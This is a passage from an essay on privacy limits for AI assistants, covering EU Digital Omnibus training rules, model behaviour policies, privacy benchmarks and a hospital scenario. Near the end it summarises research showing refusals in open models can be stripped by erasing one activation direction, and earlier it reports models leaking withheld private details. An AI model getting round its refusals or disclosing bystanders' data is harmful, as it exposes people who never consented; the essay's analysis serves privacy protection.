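A fixed purpose limits how data can be used later. If a hospital records speech to draft a patient's notes, it should not later use the recording to judge how politely the nurse spoke. Organisations tend to find new uses for data they already hold because a second use takes almost no extra effort, so the hospital should write down the purpose before it installs the microphone.

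Deletion deadlines limit the damage when other safeguards fail. Suppose an emergency department records 150 patients a day. A thief who copies all the stored audio gets recordings of about 150 people if the department deletes it after one day, and about 13,500 if it waits 90 days. With the one-day deadline, though, a patient who complains after a month can't use the recording as evidence. The hospital could let patients ask for their recording to be kept, provided that staff tell them about this option before the deadline.

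The last limit is not to train on bystanders' data. Knodel and colleagues argue that training a shared model on encrypted messages is incompatible with the encryption, even when the intentions are good, because the model may reveal parts of the messages to other users. They warn that good training text is running short, so companies are turning to data they hold privately. An equivalent rule for glasses would treat everyone in the picture except the wearer as a bystander and blur them before any image enters a training set. A model trained only on blurred pedestrians may be worse at describing real ones to blind wearers. The company can instead pay volunteers to walk down a street for its cameras, which costs more than using strangers but ensures that everyone in the dataset has agreed to be there.

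### The European dispute over training data

European law may soon move the default the other way. Under the GDPR, a company can process personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest, the processing is necessary for that interest, and the person's interests don't outweigh it. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German analysis, AI companies already often rely on this ground for training, although its use is legally contested.

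In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to settle the question with a new Article 88c, part of its Digital Omnibus package. According to a paper from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, the article clarifies when a company may rely on legitimate interest to develop and use AI. The article came with safeguards, including an unconditional right to object.

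The governments first opposed the article and then brought it back. *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, a set of slides, reports that the EU's data protection authorities advised in February 2026 that the new basis was unnecessary. In April the Council rejected it outright in a draft, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. A later draft mentioned legitimate interest only in an explanatory recital. Industry groups objected in their *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) that this gave businesses too little certainty and that countries might interpret it differently. On 21 October the Council agreed on a position restoring the article as Article 88bis. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position as a whole, as Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*.

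| | Commission's proposal | Council's position | European Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate interest as a basis for AI | Yes, in a new article | Yes, in a new article | No position yet |
| Right to object | Unconditional | The existing right, which has conditions | A draft largely keeps existing safeguards for people's rights |
| Sensitive data, such as health data | Allowed if residual | Allowed if incidental, with a duty to delete what the company finds | No position yet |

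The Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027 and will then negotiate with the other two institutions, so none of this is law. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) describes the June draft by two of its committees. That draft left some issues open because the political groups disagreed, according to *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026) by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups.

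Readers disagree about what the Council's article would do. noyb's *AI* (2026) argues that processing data "in the context of AI" would automatically be lawful and that companies' profits would typically override people's rights. KIberblick points out that the article refers to the existing legal ground, which still requires balancing interests. KIberblick has the better argument on the wording, and noyb's "automatically" goes too far. But the company does the balancing first, on its own, and a law that names AI training as a proper use of legitimate interest would make the result harder to challenge. In March, EDRi (2026) made a more careful version of noyb's point about the Commission's article, writing that people could read it as a presumption that extensive reuse of data is legal.

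The Council's change would make the right to object much weaker than in the Commission's version, which would let a person refuse unconditionally. The Council refers to Article 21 of the GDPR, under which she has to give reasons connected with her own situation, and the company may continue if it shows compelling grounds that outweigh them. Kleanthi Sardeli of noyb told Soares that the Council's text would let companies "continue training without obstacles". That is an exaggeration, since a company would have to answer each objection.

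Both versions have the same flaw for bystanders, because people can't object to a use they don't know about. If one in 50 of the people in the man's footage ever learned that a company had used it, then on average 0.2 of the ten who would refuse would find out. He would have to take about five such walks for one person to use even the unconditional right. The activist Theresia Crone told Soares that it is very hard to prove that a company trained on your data. A rule against training on bystanders would protect all ten even if none of them found out.

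The Council's rules on sensitive data are closer to such a default. According to KIberblick, companies may not deliberately collect this data for training and must delete any they find or, if deletion is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that, in an earlier draft, the exception for sensitive data did not cover data from prompts, the messages people type to an AI. That limit would have helped the man whose sister pasted his messages about his drinking into a chatbot.

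Under another change, some people could lose some of these rights. White notes in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council kept the GDPR's definition of personal data, but KIberblick explains that a new Article 25a concerns data in which codes replace names. Such data would not count as personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people behind the codes. If a hospital passed coded scans to an AI company that couldn't tell whose they were, the crash patient could still exercise her rights against the hospital, but she might have none against the company that trained on her scan.

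### Limits on what a model does

Developers need to limit the model's behaviour as well as its data use, because data rules don't stop someone from photographing a stranger and asking an AI who she is. The clearest such limit is a refusal to identify strangers from their faces. In its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), OpenAI reported that it had trained its first widely available image-reading model to refuse more than 98% of these requests. A model can still say that a woman is smiling and wearing a red coat, which is what most users need to know.

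A second limit is that the model should not infer a stranger's health or emotions. This is harder to apply because there is no sharp line between ordinary description and inference. A reasonable default lets the model describe what a passer-by would notice, such as a woman limping, but not name a condition unless someone is in danger. Saying that she probably has multiple sclerosis would give the wearer information she may not have shared with her own family. But if a man on the pavement is clutching his chest, the glasses should tell the wearer that he may be having a heart attack.

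The third limit protects people a user mentions. If a woman shares her brother's messages to ask for advice, a chatbot has to use them, since she can't describe her problem without him. But it should not bring up his drinking when she later asks for help with a speech for his wedding, and it should not help her log in to his email.

Common technical practices make this harder. Chen and colleagues explain that the standard format for conversations with a language model has a single "user" role, and that training usually aims for answers that suit that user. The brother has no role in this format and appears only in what his sister typed.

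Developers' published rules differ in how they deal with people other than the user. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which set out how its models should behave, forbid answering requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if it is somewhere online. They also forbid helping to build covert surveillance tools or comprehensive dossiers on individuals, but permit advice about relationships, which inevitably involves someone else's details. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement. It distinguishes the people whose instructions Claude acts on from everyone else, and says Claude should treat the others with care too. For example, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation without representing its interests. The constitution also lists privacy and freedom from undue surveillance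 among the values Claude should weigh.

A specific rule is easier for outsiders to check than a standard that relies on the model's judgement. If a model hands over a private person's home address, anyone can see that it broke the Model Spec. Under a judgement-based standard, the company can always say that the model weighed privacy and found something more important. Judgement works better in cases the rules don't anticipate, such as a worried daughter who asks for help working out from her father's emails whether a caller has been defrauding him. For bystanders, who will never see the conversation, checkable rules matter more, at least for faces, addresses and location. Both documents govern only how the model behaves, so a company can store a bystander's messages for years even if the model is discreet about them.

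### Do models keep to such norms?

Early benchmarks such as ConfAIde (2023) and PrivacyLens (2024) used Nissenbaum's theory to test whether models reveal information in the wrong setting. Later benchmarks test models that remember their users or act on their behalf.

In *CIMemories* (2025), Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues gave models the memories of invented users, each with more than 100 personal details, and asked them to carry out tasks such as writing a message. Each detail was necessary for some tasks and inappropriate for others. For instance, a patient's diagnosis belongs in a letter to an insurer about a claim, but not in one to a landlord. The worst model revealed up to 69% of the details it should have withheld. Models with lower rates often achieved them by leaving out details the task required.

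GPT-5 had violated the norms for only 0.1% of the details after one task, but the violations accumulated, reaching 9.6% after 40 tasks. Running the same prompts five times raised the figure to 25.1%, because the model revealed different details each time. Telling models to be careful about privacy didn't solve the problem, since they tended to share either everything or nothing.

*MAGPIE* (2025), by Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, tested agents that had to negotiate or work together on 200 tasks. Each agent held private information that mattered to the task, so it couldn't succeed by keeping quiet. Although the researchers explicitly told the agents not to share this information, GPT-5 leaked up to 35.1% of it and Gemini 2.5 Pro up to 50.7%.

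These models are more than a year old, and the newest ones may do better. Training can also reduce inappropriate disclosures. Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded models for reasoning about what a task required them to disclose. About 700 synthetic examples reduced such disclosures substantially without making the models much less useful. But all these tests use invented people and written scenarios, and most concern information that a user or a client has entrusted to the model. They are therefore weak evidence of what a model does with a stranger in the background of a video.

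If an assistant leaks something in only 1% of conversations and takes part in 200 a day, the chance of at least one leak that day is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. A hospital that relies only on the model to withhold information should therefore expect a leak on most days. It is safer to keep the information where the model can't access it, because an assistant that can't open psychiatric records won't mention their contents to a visitor.

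### An assistant in the emergency department

Suppose the hospital that treats the crash patient installs an AI assistant in its emergency department. It listens in the treatment bays, drafts notes and answers the doctors' questions. The patient is unconscious, the people with her are frightened, and the staff are too busy to explain anything, so the defaults have to do most of the work. They might look like this:

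| The assistant may | Default | Who may loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Hear | Speech in the treatment bay while staff are treating the patient, and nothing in the waiting room | The senior doctor on duty, for one patient at a time |
| Keep | The note a doctor has approved; it deletes the audio after 24 hours and never uses it for training | The patient, once she can decide, for her own words |
| Infer | The patient's condition, for her treatment; about anyone else, only an immediate danger to life | An ethics committee, for research on patients' notes |
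| Do | Advise the treating team and draft notes, but not identify faces or send anything outside the department | The senior doctor, to identify an unconscious patient from the hospital's own records |

The last column excludes the company that sells the assistant and the hospital's finance department because both would gain from looser limits and so should not decide on them. The system should log every change, and someone outside the department should read the log. Otherwise a busy senior doctor may loosen the first limit and forget to restore it.

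The friend who was driving follows the ambulance to the hospital and tells the doctor that the patient takes blood thinners. He adds that he drank two glasses of wine before they set off. The assistant should note the blood thinners because they affect her treatment, but leave out his drinking, which doesn't affect it and could reach an insurer if recorded. He mentioned it to help the doctors, in a setting where people speak freely because a life may depend on it. If relatives learn that the assistant records such remarks, they may also withhold information that doctors need.

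Suppose an AI assistant notices that a man who has just been in a crash is slurring his words. He has been drinking wine, which could be the cause, but he might be bleeding inside his skull. He isn't a patient and hasn't agreed to a medical assessment. A doctor who noticed the slurring would ask him to sit down and let her examine him, so the assistant should alert her and no one else. It should keep no record of the inference unless he becomes a patient. Putting the same observation in a police report would violate the norms of the setting where it was made, even though the information is the same.

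A man in the next bay is telling a nurse that he has HIV, and the curtain doesn't stop the sound. A directional microphone would miss most of what he says, and software can discard voices from outside the bay. Some of his words may still get through, and the assistant could attribute them to the woman whose note it is writing. The doctor has to catch that mistake before approving the note, to protect the woman's health as well as the man's privacy.

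Later an ambulance brings in an unconscious man with no wallet or phone. The default against identifying faces could hurt him, since his records may list an allergy or, like Georgette Malette, he may have refused blood. The senior doctor can let the assistant compare his face with photographs in the hospital's own records. The assistant should give the result to the treating team and then delete the measurements of his face. If a police officer wants the same search to find a suspect, the doctor cannot allow it, because she may loosen the limit only for the patient's care. The officer would need whatever legal authority the police normally need to search medical records.

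### Companies can change the rules

One objection is that companies write these limits and can change them whenever they like, so the protection a pedestrian gets depends on the company's future business plans. Knodel and colleagues note that companies have been quietly changing their terms of service to train on more of their users' data, and that the US Federal Trade Commission has raised concerns about this. Meta had added parts of a face-recognition feature while saying publicly that it was still considering the idea.

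Published rules are better than private ones because journalists, competitors and regulators can compare them with what the product does, and regulators can treat a broken promise as deception. Knodel and colleagues argue, for instance, that a messaging company should not advertise end-to-end encryption without qualification if a third party uses message content for AI by default. A company could make its promise firmer by announcing any loosening six months ahead and applying it only to data it collects afterwards. The most important limits should be in law. Lawmakers also revise defaults under pressure, as the Council's change of mind between April and October shows, but they do so in public and voters can remove them.

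### What strict defaults cost

A more serious objection is that such limits disadvantage disabled people. When OpenAI tested its image-reading model with Be My Eyes, an app that describes the world to blind and partially sighted people, many users asked for descriptions of the faces of people they met and people in photographs. They pointed out that sighted people get this information by looking. A model that refuses to discuss faces at all denies it to blind people in order to protect passers-by whom sighted people can already see.

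A blind man's smart glasses should describe a face in as much detail as a considerate sighted friend would. That standard doesn't extend to naming strangers, since a sighted person can't tell a stranger's name from her face either. But sighted people do recognise their friends, and a blind man may want to as well. His friends could let their phones identify them to his glasses over a short-range radio signal, so that the glasses never have to measure anyone's face. This would work less well than face recognition, because phones run out of battery and friends forget to set it up. If he can't manage without face recognition, the case for an exception is strongest in his own home, where he can tell his visitors about it.

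Strict limits can also harm patients. If the hospital deletes all audio after a day and never trains on it, the next version of the assistant may understand some accents badly, and patients with those accents will get worse care. The hospital can ask recovered patients for permission to use their recordings, but this would leave out those who die or never recover, a gap that also distorts surveys of deferred consent. The speech of these missing patients may be the hardest to understand. An ethics committee could allow limited use of their recordings inside the hospital. Letting the company train on every patient's recordings would go far beyond what this problem requires.

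### Models that anyone can change

The last objection concerns open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run and alter them. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) showed that erasing a single pattern from a model's internal activity largely stopped it from refusing requests, in all 13 open chat models tested. A stalker with some technical skill can do the same, or download a version that somebody else has altered. Behavioural limits in an open model therefore restrain casual users but not the determined ones whom the woman hiding from her former husband has to fear.

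Limits outside the model are harder to remove. To put a name to a face, software needs a collection of named faces to compare it with. In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, connected Meta's glasses to a face search engine and to websites that sell personal details, and could find out the names of strangers they met. The glasses had no face recognition to switch off. The students relied on the search engine's stock of faces and the address lists, and a regulator can act against the companies that offer them. Limits on data are also harder to remove, because no altered model can find the woman's face in the glasses' footage if they never stored it.

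Organisations are also easier to hold to a limit than individuals. A hospital that runs an open model is still subject to data protection law and inspections, and its staff can report it. It matters little there that someone could remove the model's refusals, because the hospital's own rules govern what the assistant may open, keep and send. No default can restrain a private person with an altered model, a camera and a folder of photographs of his former wife. Only criminal law applies to him, and usually only after she has found out.
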